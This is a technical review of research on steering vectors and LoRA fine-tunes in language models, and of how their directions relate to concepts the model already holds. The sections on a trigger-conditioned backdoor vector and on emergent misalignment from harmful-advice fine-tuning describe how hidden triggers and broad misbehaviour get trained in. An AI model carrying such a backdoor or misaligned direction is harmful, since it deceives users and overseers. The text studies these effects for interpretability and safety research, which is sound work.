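When every layer has its own vector, it is hard to tell which vectors matter. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues trained a vector at just one layer, starting from zero, and repeated this for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used a larger set of problems, DeepScaleR, and at each training step the model generated 16 answers to each of 128 problems. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, including MATH and the American competition AIME.

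Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 14.3% before training, 43.8% after full fine-tuning and 42.9% with a trained vector at every layer. The best single vectors, in the middle of the network, reached about 40%. Each has 3,584 trained numbers, one per dimension of the model's residual stream, and gave nearly nine tenths of the gain from training all 7 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 11.7%, 26.4% and 25.8% in the same three conditions, and 24.7% with the best single vector.

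These base scores come from sampling, in which the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. When Sinii and colleagues made the untrained models always choose the most likely token, Qwen scored 24.8% and Llama 21.5%. This change requires no training, yet it closes about a third of the gap to full fine-tuning in Qwen and two thirds in Llama. Part of the gain from training therefore comes from raising the probability of tokens that were already likely. This doesn't explain the whole gain, because the fully trained Qwen model reached 46.0% when it also always chose the most likely token.

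In Qwen, vectors at layers 23 and 24 brought the model only to about 21%, while vectors at neighbouring layers reached 35% or more. Sinii and colleagues traced the problem to the normalization at the start of layer 25, and a vector trained just after that step recovered most of the loss. A low score at one layer can therefore reflect how the next layer rescales the residual stream rather than the lack of a useful direction.

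### Moving vectors between related models

If fine-tuning leaves a model's directions mostly unchanged, a vector trained on one model should also work in related models. Sinii and colleagues trained vectors at every layer of one model and inserted them into another of the same family and size. They scored the result on a scale where 0 is the recipient's performance with no vectors and 1 is its performance with its own trained vectors.

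Vectors from base models did best in instruction-tuned ones, scoring 0.94 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.55 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B. From instruction-tuned to base models, the scores were only 0.38, 0.36 and 0.28. The mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the most uneven results. Its vectors scored 0.74 in the base model but −0.34 in the instruction-tuned one. The negative score reflects a small drop in accuracy, from 35.8% to 34.8%, and the instruction-tuned model's own vectors raised accuracy only to 38.9%. Transfer in the opposite direction failed more badly, as vectors from the instruction-tuned model raised the mathematics model's accuracy from 14.3% to only 15.8%, while its own vectors raised it to 42.8%.

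The 0.74 for Llama depends on the prompt template. In that test, the instruction-tuned model received its problems in the base model's template, and the transferred vectors raised its accuracy from 3.3% to 17.0%. In the template that Sinii and colleagues normally used for the instruction-tuned model, it scored 11.8% without vectors, 11.7% with the transferred ones, and 26.1% with its own. The base model's vectors may have helped partly by compensating for a template that the instruction-tuned model handles badly.

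Successful transfer is weak evidence for the concept reading, because two models with similar weights should respond similarly to the same change in a bias term, whatever it represents. The template result is harder to reconcile with a general direction for careful reasoning, which should help in either format. But other kinds of steering vectors can also transfer poorly. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar used a linear probe to find a direction for human-like cognitive biases. The direction controlled Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but did not transfer cleanly to a model of the same architecture trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1.

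### Whether a vector can only amplify

Sinii and colleagues concluded from their first set of results that reinforcement learning amplifies reasoning skills already present in the base model. They based this on what they call a working assumption, that a steering vector "can only amplify features that the original network ...". Their accuracy table cannot test this assumption, because the same accuracies could appear if vectors could also build something new. In the abstract of the version published in November 2025, they leave the conclusion out and say instead that their results lower the known upper limit on how many trained parameters this kind of reasoning needs.

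Part of the assumption is sound. A constant carries no information about the prompt, so h + v gives later layers no information about the problem that h didn't already give them. The restriction is severe at the last layer, where, ignoring the final normalization, v adds a fixed amount to each token's logit, the same at every position. If a token gains 2 relative to all the others, its odds rise by a factor of 7.4, which raises a probability of 10% to 45% but a probability of 0.01% only to 0.07%. "Amplify" is a fair description of this effect, and it fits the last-layer vector that mostly made Qwen begin with "To".

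When v is added at an earlier layer, it passes through nonlinear functions, so it can change what a unit computes even though it is constant. Suppose a unit has two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and it outputs x₁ + x₂ + b when this sum is positive and zero otherwise. With b = 0, the unit is active if either input is 1, and with b = −1, it is active only if both are. Changing b therefore makes the unit detect a combination of inputs without any change to its weights. A constant vector can produce behaviour that depends on the input in the same way. If the network counts as already containing the second unit because its weights allowed it, then "already contains" covers everything that any vector could bring about, and the assumption is true by definition.

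Ben-Zaken and colleagues discuss a more extreme case from earlier work. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues took image-recognition networks with random weights and trained only their batch-norm layers, which rescale and shift the activations. The networks reached reasonable accuracy, although random weights contain no learned features to amplify. The comparison with steering is loose, because batch-norm layers can rescale individual units and a steering vector can't. A vector also can't set each unit's threshold separately, because in Llama-3.1-8B it has only 4,096 numbers, while the next MLP alone has 14,336 hidden units.

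Better evidence for amplification comes from even smaller updates. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used reinforcement learning to bring a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K by training 13 numbers, which occupy 26 bytes. Their method is called TinyLoRA. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives its formula:

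ΔW = UΣ(Σᵢ vᵢPᵢ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from factorizing the frozen weight matrix into input and output directions, the Pᵢ are fixed random matrices, and only the numbers vᵢ are trained. The update can therefore only change the connections between directions that the matrix already uses. The 13 trained numbers take up 26 bytes, enough for 26 letters but far too little for the rules of arithmetic, so nearly all of the skill must have been in the model beforehand. The steering result is weaker evidence of existing skill because steering vectors can hold much more information. At two bytes per number, the 131,072 numbers in Llama's vectors take up as much space as 40,000 words of English, and Subramani and colleagues showed that a single vector of 768 numbers can make GPT-2 reproduce a given sentence. However, the change a TinyLoRA update makes depends on the input, while a steering vector adds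 a constant, so the 13-parameter result is better evidence of what the model already knew than of what a constant can do.

The training method also favours amplification. If every answer in a batch is wrong, every reward equals the average and the batch has no effect on the vector, so only problems that the model sometimes solves can change it. Sinii and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem from Llama-3.1-8B, which began at about 1% on GSM8K. If every problem had that chance of success, about three quarters of the batches would contain at least one correct answer, compared with about a sixth of batches of 16. Morris and colleagues found that supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce given solutions, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning did to reach the same performance. So when a small update suffices, this is partly because of reinforcement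 learning, and a vector trained on target texts may have to hold much more that is new to the model.

The results in *BitFit* have a similar limit. Ben-Zaken and colleagues take them to support the hypothesis that fine-tuning mainly exposes knowledge from pretraining. But on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, training just the biases beat full fine-tuning only when there were few examples. Full fine-tuning did better with more examples, as one would expect if training the biases can't capture everything in a large dataset.

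LoRA's advantage over vectors is another clue about what a constant vector lacks. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, the vectors scored 6.6 points below full fine-tuning, and LoRA scored 1.1 points below. Sinii and colleagues say that LoRA always closes the remaining gap, but in Llama-3.1-8B on MATH it closed less than half, and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it did slightly worse than the vectors. They suspect that vectors fall short because a vector adds the same thing at every token. Their comparison can't confirm this, because the LoRAs also had more directions and 18 times as many parameters.

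Adila and colleagues come closer to isolating the cause by comparing one constant vector per layer with one rank-1 adapter per layer, which also adds a single direction but varies the amount with the input. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Gemma 3 1B scored 74.2% with constant vectors, 83.1% with rank-1 adapters and 83.3% with full fine-tuning. Nearly the whole gap between constant vectors and full fine-tuning therefore came from being unable to vary the amount. On ListOps, a set of nested operations on lists of digits, Qwen 3 4B scored 65.3% with constant vectors, 63.6% with rank-1 adapters and 77.1% with full fine-tuning. Rank-8 adapters reached 74.0%, so the model needed more directions for this task.

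Neither result shows that the adapters created an ability. An adapter that amplifies an existing feature only where it is useful would also beat a vector that amplifies it everywhere. For the same reason, the base model may already have a skill even when a vector falls short of full fine-tuning.

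## Fine-tunes that turn out to be a single vector

Unlike a steering vector, a LoRA can change what it adds to a model's activations depending on the input. On some tasks, though, a trained LoRA adds nearly the same vector for every input. Wang and colleagues found this while studying out-of-context reasoning, in which a fine-tuned model answers questions unlike any in its training data by using facts that the training examples only imply.

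They gave Gemma 3 12B three main tasks. The risky/safe task tests whether the model can report the attitude to risk it has learned. In the locations task, the training examples give distances and compass directions between real cities and a place called something like "City 12345". The model must then give the place's real name and other facts about it. In the functions task, the model learns to predict the outputs of a Python function named with six random letters, and must then say what the function does.

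### What the LoRA adds at each token

Wang and colleagues trained rank-64 LoRAs on the MLPs, either in every layer or in only one. On the risky/safe task, a LoRA at a single layer between about 20 and 30 did as well as LoRAs at all layers. On the locations and functions tasks, the all-layer version almost completely failed the test questions, while a LoRA at one well-chosen layer could answer some of them. Wang and colleagues think the single-layer LoRA did better because it overfitted less.

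A rank-64 LoRA can push in 64 independent directions, but this one pushed along a single line, even on text unrelated to its training data. The researchers recorded the vector it added at 40 token positions, half from a training example and half from a passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet. Across all 780 pairs of these vectors, the absolute value of the cosine similarity was almost always close to 1.

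Cosine similarity ignores length, and taking the absolute value removes the sign. If u is the shared direction and the LoRA adds aᵢu at token i, the absolute cosines would be the same whether aᵢ stayed at 1 or varied between 5 and −5. So this test shows that the rank-64 LoRA behaved like a rank-1 LoRA, but not that it added a constant vector.

Wang and colleagues extracted a single vector from the LoRA's additions and added it at a fixed strength. They tried both the first principal component and the average of the additions, each scaled to length 1. For the function 3x + 2, these vectors matched the LoRA at early layers, but their results varied more and they generalised less well. The variation in how much the LoRA adds therefore seems to matter somewhat, though the constant part accounts for much of the effect.

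Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, offer a reason why a fine-tune can turn out to be a single vector. They ran models on ordinary web text before and after narrow fine-tuning and averaged the change in activations at each of the first five tokens. Adding this average to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data, even in reply to unrelated prompts. When they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along that direction with the original model's, the loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models tested, and the loss on web text fell in two.

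Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example shares a topic or a slant, a constant push towards it lowers the loss on all of them, and the data contains no unrelated text on which the push would raise the loss. If so, broader training data should weaken the effect, and it did. When they mixed in twice as much web text as fine-tuning text, steering with the average difference had close to no effect. For Llama 3.2 1B, a tenth as much web text as fine-tuning text was enough, although the model also learned the intended material less well. Chat tuning, which covers many kinds of request, left little or no detectable trace. The finding that a fine-tune is nearly a single vector therefore applies to narrow fine-tunes, and may not extend to the much broader training that turns a base model into a chat model.

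### Training the vector directly

Wang and colleagues also trained vectors starting from a random vector of length 1. On all three tasks, the model answered the test questions at least as well with these vectors as with the LoRAs.

These vectors were constant, but Wang and colleagues chose where to add them. In the risky/safe task, they added the vector only at the last token before the answer, and in the other two tasks, only at the tokens of the code name. A vector for "City 12345" therefore did not have to detect whether the text was about that city. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) does something similar for image generators, using vectors that vary by stage of generation but not by prompt.

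The locations task is the hardest of the three to explain as a surface bias. The vector is trained on distances and directions for a city with a meaningless code name, yet the steered model can also name the city and answer other questions about it. The knowledge needed for those answers has to come from the model's weights, so the vector must let later layers connect the code name to what the model already knows about the city.

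This supports one part of Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, that existing circuits use the vector for tasks outside its training, but the rest remains unproven. When they compared trained vectors with the difference between the model's activations on the real concept and on its code name, the cosine similarity was very low, so they found no evidence that training had found a representation the model already used. They also hypothesize that LoRA and direct training both "find this vector", which suggests there is only one, but retraining on the functions task from different random starts gave vectors with low cosine similarity to each other. If several directions give access to the same knowledge, the model may well have the concept without any one of those vectors being its representation.

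### A constant vector that responds to a trigger

In a fourth task, the model had to take the risky option when a trigger was present and the safe option otherwise. Wang and colleagues added the same vector at the last token before the answer, whether or not the trigger was present. The steered model still chose correctly on nearly all of the held-out examples.

Models with the vector could not report what they had learned. When asked about the backdoor, they and the models with a LoRA both did worse than the original model. The conditional choice is still puzzling, because the vector contains no information about the prompt.

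Attention provides a way for a constant to have a conditional effect. As with the query biases in BitFit, the shift r that a steering vector causes in the last token's query changes each token's attention score by an amount that depends on that token's key. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, work this out for steering applied directly to queries. The score of token j relative to token m changes by

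r·(kⱼ − kₘ)/√d′

where kⱼ and kₘ are the two tokens' keys and d′ is the attention head's number of dimensions. The same r can therefore redirect attention strongly in one prompt and barely at all in another.

Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens, one of which is the trigger, and r raises the trigger's score by 5 without changing the others. Since e⁵ is about 148, the trigger's share rises from 10% to 148/157, or 94%. If the trigger is absent, the head's attention doesn't change.

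Wang and colleagues propose that the trigger's value vector, which the head copies from that token, happens to push towards risk. The steering vector would then only have to direct attention to the trigger. The model also has to choose safely when there is no trigger, so the steering vector might push directly towards safety, and the trigger's contribution would outweigh that push when the trigger is present.

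To test the role of attention, Wang and colleagues ran the steered model but replaced the last token's queries with those from the unsteered model, from some layer i to the final layer. When they replaced the queries at every layer, the trigger stopped working, though this should have made little difference if the vector worked only by shifting the MLPs. The altered queries are therefore necessary for the trigger to work, but the test doesn't show that attention moves to the trigger or that the trigger's value vector encodes risk. They call their evidence preliminary.

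Other steering vectors depend much less on attention. When Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered three models towards or away from refusal in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, holding all attention scores at their unsteered values reduced performance by only 8.83%. Sinii and colleagues found that their mathematics vector at the second-to-last layer left attention patterns largely intact. So the backdoor's failure after query patching is probably not a general result of removing a steering vector's effect on attention.

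Without the trigger, the backdoor vector makes the model choose safely, so it cannot simply point towards risk. It seems to contain a rule linking the trigger to a choice, and a pretrained model presumably has no concept for that rule. This favours the fine-tune reading, even if the rule works through keys and values the model already had.

### Self-description and its limits

Bozoukov and colleagues repeated the comparison between LoRAs and vectors on other models and behaviours. They fine-tuned models to make risky choices, to write insecure code, and to play a word game in which the model tries to make a person say a target word, "ring" or "spring", without saying it first. The models then answered questions about their own behaviour, such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The table gives the share of answers that a judge classified as self-aware.

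| Method | Risk | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 LoRA, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 LoRA, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| LoRA-derived vector | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Trained vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The trained vectors matched or slightly beat the rank-1 LoRAs that the LoRA-derived vectors came from. The larger LoRA still did best on the word game, which Bozoukov and colleagues attribute to the game's greater complexity.

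Calling these answers self-aware may overstate what the vectors do. Several questions ask for one word, and one asks the model to pick the target word from a list of ten. A vector that made "insecure" or "ring" more likely in any conversation would produce high scores on such questions even if the model had no access to facts about itself. A bias towards one word would help less with other questions, such as one asking for a dictionary definition of the target word, but a bias towards the topic might be enough.

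Bozoukov and colleagues then asked whether different behaviours share a direction for self-awareness. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on risky choices and insecure code, and the two trained vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.01. Comparing all three kinds of vector (the LoRA's B column, the LoRA-derived vector and the trained vector) gave nine cosines between −0.27 and 0.19. Most of the signs mean little, because a principal component can point either way along its line and flipping both B and A leaves a LoRA unchanged. Even for the pair with the largest cosine in magnitude, only 7% (0.27²) of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

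The vectors barely worked outside their own domain. Risk vectors scored 0.18 to 0.22 on questions about insecure code, and insecure-code vectors scored 0.10 or 0.11 on questions about risk. When Bozoukov and colleagues removed the insecure-code directions from the risk vectors, the risk vectors still scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on questions about risk. This result adds little evidence beyond the cosine similarities, because removing at most 7% of a vector's squared length leaves it nearly unchanged.

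These results count against a general self-awareness direction, and they rule out the simple explanation that both fine-tunes push the model towards the same general carelessness. They are consistent with the concept reading, which predicts that a vector about risk and a vector about code security would differ and that the model's ordinary question-answering circuits could use both.

### A general and a narrow solution

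Fine-tuning a chat model on harmful advice in one domain, such as medicine, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is a useful case because the model could fit the training data in at least two ways, by learning to give harmful advice in general or only about medicine.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found both solutions. Ordinary fine-tuning produced the general one. To get the narrow one, they added a penalty to the loss:

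L = −log P(Y | X) + β·KL

Here Y is the bad medical advice, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's probabilities have moved from the original model's on questions outside medicine, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Training with the penalty could produce a model that gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to general questions. The method also worked when training only a single steering vector.

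So there is a direction that makes the model give harmful medical advice but has little effect on other topics. Like the backdoor vector, it is constant but has a conditional effect. This weakens any inference from "a vector produces this behaviour" to "the model already had a concept of this behaviour", because gradient descent found a vector for harmfulness only in medicine, which is a much less plausible concept for a language model to have learned from its training text than harmfulness in general.

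Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions in several ways. The general one reached a lower loss on the medical data, and reached it with smaller parameters. It was also more robust. They changed each solution x to

x′ = √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y

where y is perpendicular to x and ε controls the amount of noise, and the loss of the narrow solution rose faster. When they started from the narrow solution, dropped the penalty and went on training, both steering vectors and LoRAs drifted back to the general solution.

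General harmfulness fits the medical data better than harmfulness only in medicine, possibly because log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose the general solution gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 on every question, for a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.11. The narrow solution detects that 95% of the questions are medical and gives the bad answer a probability of 0.95 on those, but it misses the other 5% and gives the bad answer only 0.01. Its average probability is slightly higher, at 0.903, but its average loss is 0.28. An imperfect test for medical questions can therefore raise the average loss, although nobody has shown that this happens in these models.

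Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a less harmful solution without using a penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including ones that repeatedly raise the learning rate, which might move training from one solution to another. They found no run that was meaningfully better aligned than another at an equal or lower training loss. However, changing the learning rate is a mild intervention that does not steer training towards the narrow solution.

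### Whether there is one general direction

Soligo and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge to the same linear representation of misalignment. This would be good evidence that the concept existed before fine-tuning, since independent fine-tunes would otherwise be unlikely to converge.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, add evidence about which parts of the model produce the behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each fine-tuned model, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each head's fine-tuned output moved the original model towards the fine-tuned model's misalignment direction. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three models. Three random top fives would share fewer than 0.001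 heads on average (125/368²). The overlap expected by chance is higher than this, because heads just before the layer where they measured the direction have an advantage in the ranking.

Replacing the output of the top five heads in each model with the original model's output reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Replacing random heads from the same layers had a much smaller effect or none. This experiment used only nine prompts, but it suggests that the three fine-tunes rely on much of the same mechanism.

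All three datasets consist of people asking for advice, and the agreement seems to depend on that. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, computed misalignment directions from models they fine-tuned on a wider range of data. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the average cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. They also rewrote some datasets as code while keeping the content. In Qwen2.5-32B, the similarity between the directions for unpopular aesthetic preferences and medical advice fell from 0.80 to −0.12 after they rewrote the aesthetic preferences as Python functions.

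The Olmo model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Erasing its own misalignment direction cut this to 1.30%, but erasing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. A direction that promotes misalignment in one fine-tune may therefore suppress it in another. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also reports nearly orthogonal misalignment directions across its datasets and rejects the idea of a single "evilness" vector.

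These comparisons use contrastive directions from fine-tuned models rather than directly trained vectors, so they cannot show how many trained vectors would produce general misalignment. They do narrow the claim of convergence, because fine-tunes on similar kinds of conversation produce similar directions, but the similarity can disappear when only the format changes. If the directions encoded a concept of harm that the model used everywhere, they should depend less on whether the harmful content comes as advice or as code.

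### Which directions gradient descent prefers

Some of this follows from how training starts. For a small vector v added to an unsteered model, the loss is approximately

L(v) ≈ L(0) + g·v

where g is the average of the gradients from the individual examples. Among all vectors of a given small length, the one pointing along −g lowers the loss most. Averaging tends to cancel whatever differs between examples and keep what they share. So gradient descent begins with the direction that has the largest effect, per unit of length, on the behaviour common to the examples.

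Every example in a dataset of bad medical advice is harmful, and none comes from outside medicine, so good behaviour outside medicine contributes nothing to g. A vector that also restricts the harm to medicine has to use some of its length to do so, and this doesn't lower the loss on any example. With the KL penalty, the restriction does lower the total loss. In the backdoor data, a restriction lowered the loss from the start, because the data included prompts both with and without the trigger, and gradient descent found a conditional vector. The approximation holds only for small v, but it fits the finding that the general solution needs smaller parameters.

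Gradient descent favors directions with large effects, which may or may not represent concepts. If many circuits already use a direction for harmfulness, a small push along it will have a large effect, and gradient descent will find it early. But in the toy network from Makelov and colleagues, the same preference sent most of the effect through a silent unit, with no concept involved.

Soligo and colleagues also found that the general solution is more influential than the narrow one on text like the model's pretraining data. This better supports the concept reading, because that text is unrelated to the fine-tuning task. The evidence would be stronger still if the original model's activations varied along the direction depending on whether the text contained harmful content, since pushing activations along a direction can have a large influence even if they never vary along it on their own.

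What the model represented before fine-tuning affects where misalignment appears. Li and colleagues measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. The farther away a prompt was, the less misaligned the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. Zhang and colleagues predicted 20–50% of the variance in alignment scores after fine-tuning from activations recorded beforehand.

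These predictions rely on how the model represents the prompts, and they don't show that it already had a representation of misalignment for gradient descent to find. Li and colleagues tested this more directly by telling four of the original models to act evil. On an unfiltered set of prompts, models fine-tuned on insecure code showed the usual pattern, with an average correlation of −0.75. For the models that were only told to act evil, the correlation ranged from −0.66 to 0.69 and averaged −0.08. If fine-tuning simply switched on the same evil persona as the instruction, the patterns should have been similar.

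## How far trained vectors point the same way as contrastive ones

If gradient descent finds directions that a model already uses, a trained vector should point roughly the same way as a contrastive direction for the same concept. Most measured cosine similarities between the two are low. But contrastive directions for the same behaviour also differ from each other, and vectors with low cosine similarity can have nearly the same effect.

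### Trained vectors compared with other vectors

One of the higher figures is for two trained vectors. On the risky/safe task, a vector trained at layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B to produce safe choices had a cosine of about 0.5 with a LoRA-derived vector for the same behaviour. This is about thirty times the chance level, but only a quarter of one vector's squared length lies along the other. Neither vector is contrastive, so the figure only shows how far two ways of training on the same task can diverge.

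The cosines were much lower on the functions task, where Wang and colleagues compared trained vectors with the difference between the model's activations on a function's real name and on its code name. This contrastive direction also worked as a steering vector at early layers. Yet a trained vector was no closer to the contrastive direction for its own function than to those for other functions. If the two had shared even a modest component specific to the function, the matching pair should have had a higher cosine than the mismatched pairs.

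The vectors trained with different random seeds may have low cosines with each other partly because each run started from its own random vector of length 1, nearly perpendicular to the others. If training adds the same vector of length L to two such starting points, perpendicular to both, the cosine between the results is L²/(L² + 1), which is 0.9 for L = 3 but only 0.1 for L = 1/3. Random starts mattered less for Subramani and colleagues' sentence vectors, perhaps because exactly reproducing a whole sentence constrains a vector more than predicting one function's outputs does.

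### How much contrastive directions disagree

These low cosines are less informative because contrastive directions can also differ from one another. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed contrastive directions from seven types of prompt. The directions often differed, though no type of prompt clearly produced the best steering.

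Braun reports cosines between vectors made from different prompt formats, for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Some formats end with the answer, as in the method of Panickssery and colleagues, and others stop just before it. Some add an instruction, five examples or both. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. The range was 0.25 to 0.86 among formats that include the answer and 0.32 to 0.44 among formats that stop before it, so the lowest cosines were between a vector from one group and a vector from the other. This makes sense because a model about to write an answer does different computation from a model that has just read one.

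Noise from small samples doesn't explain the disagreement. With prompts that contain an instruction and stop before the answer, vectors computed from only ten pairs of texts already agreed with a cosine above 0.95 for most behaviours. Each format seems to have a stable direction of its own. (Part of that stability may come from the instruction, if its wording contributes the same difference to every pair.)

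Even within one behaviour, the difference between the positive and negative activations for a single pair of texts can point in a different direction from the average difference. A single difference is typically about twice as long as the average for the behaviours that are easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. The average is shorter because parts of the individual differences cancel. If the individual differences are all about M times as long as their average, their mean cosine with it is about 1/M, which is about 0.5 for the easiest behaviours and less than 0.25 for the hardest.

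Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction approximates the behaviour well. A trained vector for such a behaviour has no clear direction to match, so a low cosine is weak evidence about the training. Even for other behaviours, a cosine of 0.3 between a trained vector and a contrastive direction would be unremarkable, since two contrastive directions may be no closer to each other. The functions result is harder to explain this way, because the trained vectors weren't even closer to the matching function than to the others.

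### Why the two recipes should give different vectors

Suppose training starts at v = 0 and uses plain gradient descent. For the i-th target token, let Jᵢ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's logits with respect to the activations at the steering layer. (If the experimenter adds v at several positions, Jᵢ is the sum of the derivatives for all of them.) Let qᵢ be the model's probabilities for the next token, and let yᵢ have a 1 for the target token and a 0 for every other token. The gradient of the loss on this token is Jᵢᵀ(qᵢ − yᵢ), so the first step with learning rate η gives

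v₁ = (η/N) Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ(yᵢ − qᵢ)

Now take a direction u along which a small change has no effect on the output, so that Jᵢu = 0 for every i. Its dot product with the first step is

u · v₁ = (η/N) Σᵢ (Jᵢu) · (yᵢ − qᵢ) = 0

The first step has no component along u, however much the model's natural activations vary in that direction. Later steps don't either, as long as u remains inert.

A difference of means contains whatever separates two sets of inputs on average, whether or not later layers use that information to choose the next token. To get a contrastive direction for refusal, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the model's mean activation on harmless instructions from its mean activation on harmful requests. The result includes any average differences between the sets' subjects and phrasing. Conversely, a trained vector can have components that a difference of means lacks. In the toy network from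 Makelov and colleagues, gradient descent put most of the vector on a unit that is always inactive, where a difference of means is zero.

Training by gradient descent doesn't always lead away from the difference of means. Im and Li work out the first step for a linear classifier, which learns to tell positive activations pᵢ from negative ones nᵢ. It estimates the probability that an activation h is positive as σ(w·h), where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. At w = 0, every estimate is ½, and the first step is

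w₁ = (η/4N)(Σᵢ pᵢ − Σᵢ nᵢ)

The classifier's first training step points exactly along the difference of means. A classifier multiplies the activations by its weights, so its gradient is a weighted sum of activations. Steering adds v to the activations, so its gradient is a weighted sum of the later layers' derivatives, and the activations only affect where those derivatives are evaluated. Im and Li warn that later steps can move the classifier away from the difference of means, especially with few examples. In their data on whether a model accepts correction, though, the two directions still looked similar after training, and the classifier's vector was much shorter.

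The argument about trained vectors holds only approximately in practice, because Cheng and colleagues and Sinii and colleagues both used Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each coordinate. Adam's first step moves every coordinate by almost the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. If the downhill direction is (3, 1), Adam moves along (1, 1), which is partly perpendicular to the gradient. When the gradient's coordinates follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the cosine between Adam's first step and the downhill direction is about √(2/π), or 0.80. About 36% of the step's squared length then lies in perpendicular directions, some of which may be inert.

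The loss does not remove an inert component once Adam has added it. Weight decay would shrink it along with the rest of the vector, but neither team used any. A trained vector can therefore contain inert components, as a contrastive direction can, and there is no reason for the two to contain the same ones.

### What ordinary cosine misses

Suppose the activations have five coordinates and later layers read only the first. Plain gradient descent from zero gives a trained vector along that coordinate, such as t = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The contrastive texts also differ in ways that don't affect the output, so the contrastive vector is c = (1, 3, 2, 1, 1). Their dot product is 1 and their lengths are 1 and 4, so their cosine is only 0.25, but adding either one changes the output by the same amount. A high cosine can also be misleading, because (−1, 3, 2, 1, 1) has a cosine of 0.875 with c and the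 opposite effect.

But inert components can't fully explain why contrastive directions disagree, because two vectors that differed only in inert parts would have the same effect on every prompt. Braun found that behaviours that are easy to steer with one format tend to be easy to steer with the others, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of formats. Across individual prompts, however, the correlations were much more mixed, and many were negative for vectors from one of the five-example formats.

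Cosine also depends on the scale of each coordinate. If earlier layers in the five-coordinate model wrote the last four coordinates at a tenth of their size, the output would stay the same, because later layers don't read those coordinates. But c would become (1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), and its cosine with t would rise to 0.93. Real models also rescale coordinates. Wang and colleagues added their trained vectors to an MLP's output just before a normalization step that multiplies each coordinate by its own learned weight, so the cosine between two vectors can differ before and after that step.

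One remedy is to weight directions by their effect on the output, replacing the dot product a·b with

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀGb

where G is the average of JᵢᵀJᵢ. This is the average dot product between Jᵢa and Jᵢb, which are the changes that small additions of a and b make to the logits. (A full version would first subtract the average change across all tokens, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.) Inert directions then count for nothing. The cosine between t and c becomes 1, and the cosine between c and (−1, 3, 2, 1, 1) becomes −1. Kiho Park and colleagues have proposed a related measure, which they call a causal inner product.

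A high cosine would not show that a trained vector encodes a concept, because cosine doesn't measure the route by which a vector changes the output. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the trained vector and the contrastive direction would have a cosine of 1 despite the silent unit. To find out whether two vectors change the output by the same route, researchers have to trace their effects through the layers between the point where the vectors are added and the output.

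### Different directions with similar effects

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) give an early example of nearly perpendicular interventions that all worked. They compared several ways of making a model mention one of ten topics, such as coffee or yoga. With the logit lens and a trained variant of it, they raised the score of a topic word and converted the altered scores back into activations. They also strengthened sparse autoencoder features and added linear probe weights or differences of means to the activations. The changes made with the two lenses were nearly perpendicular to those made with autoencoders, even when all of them succeeded.

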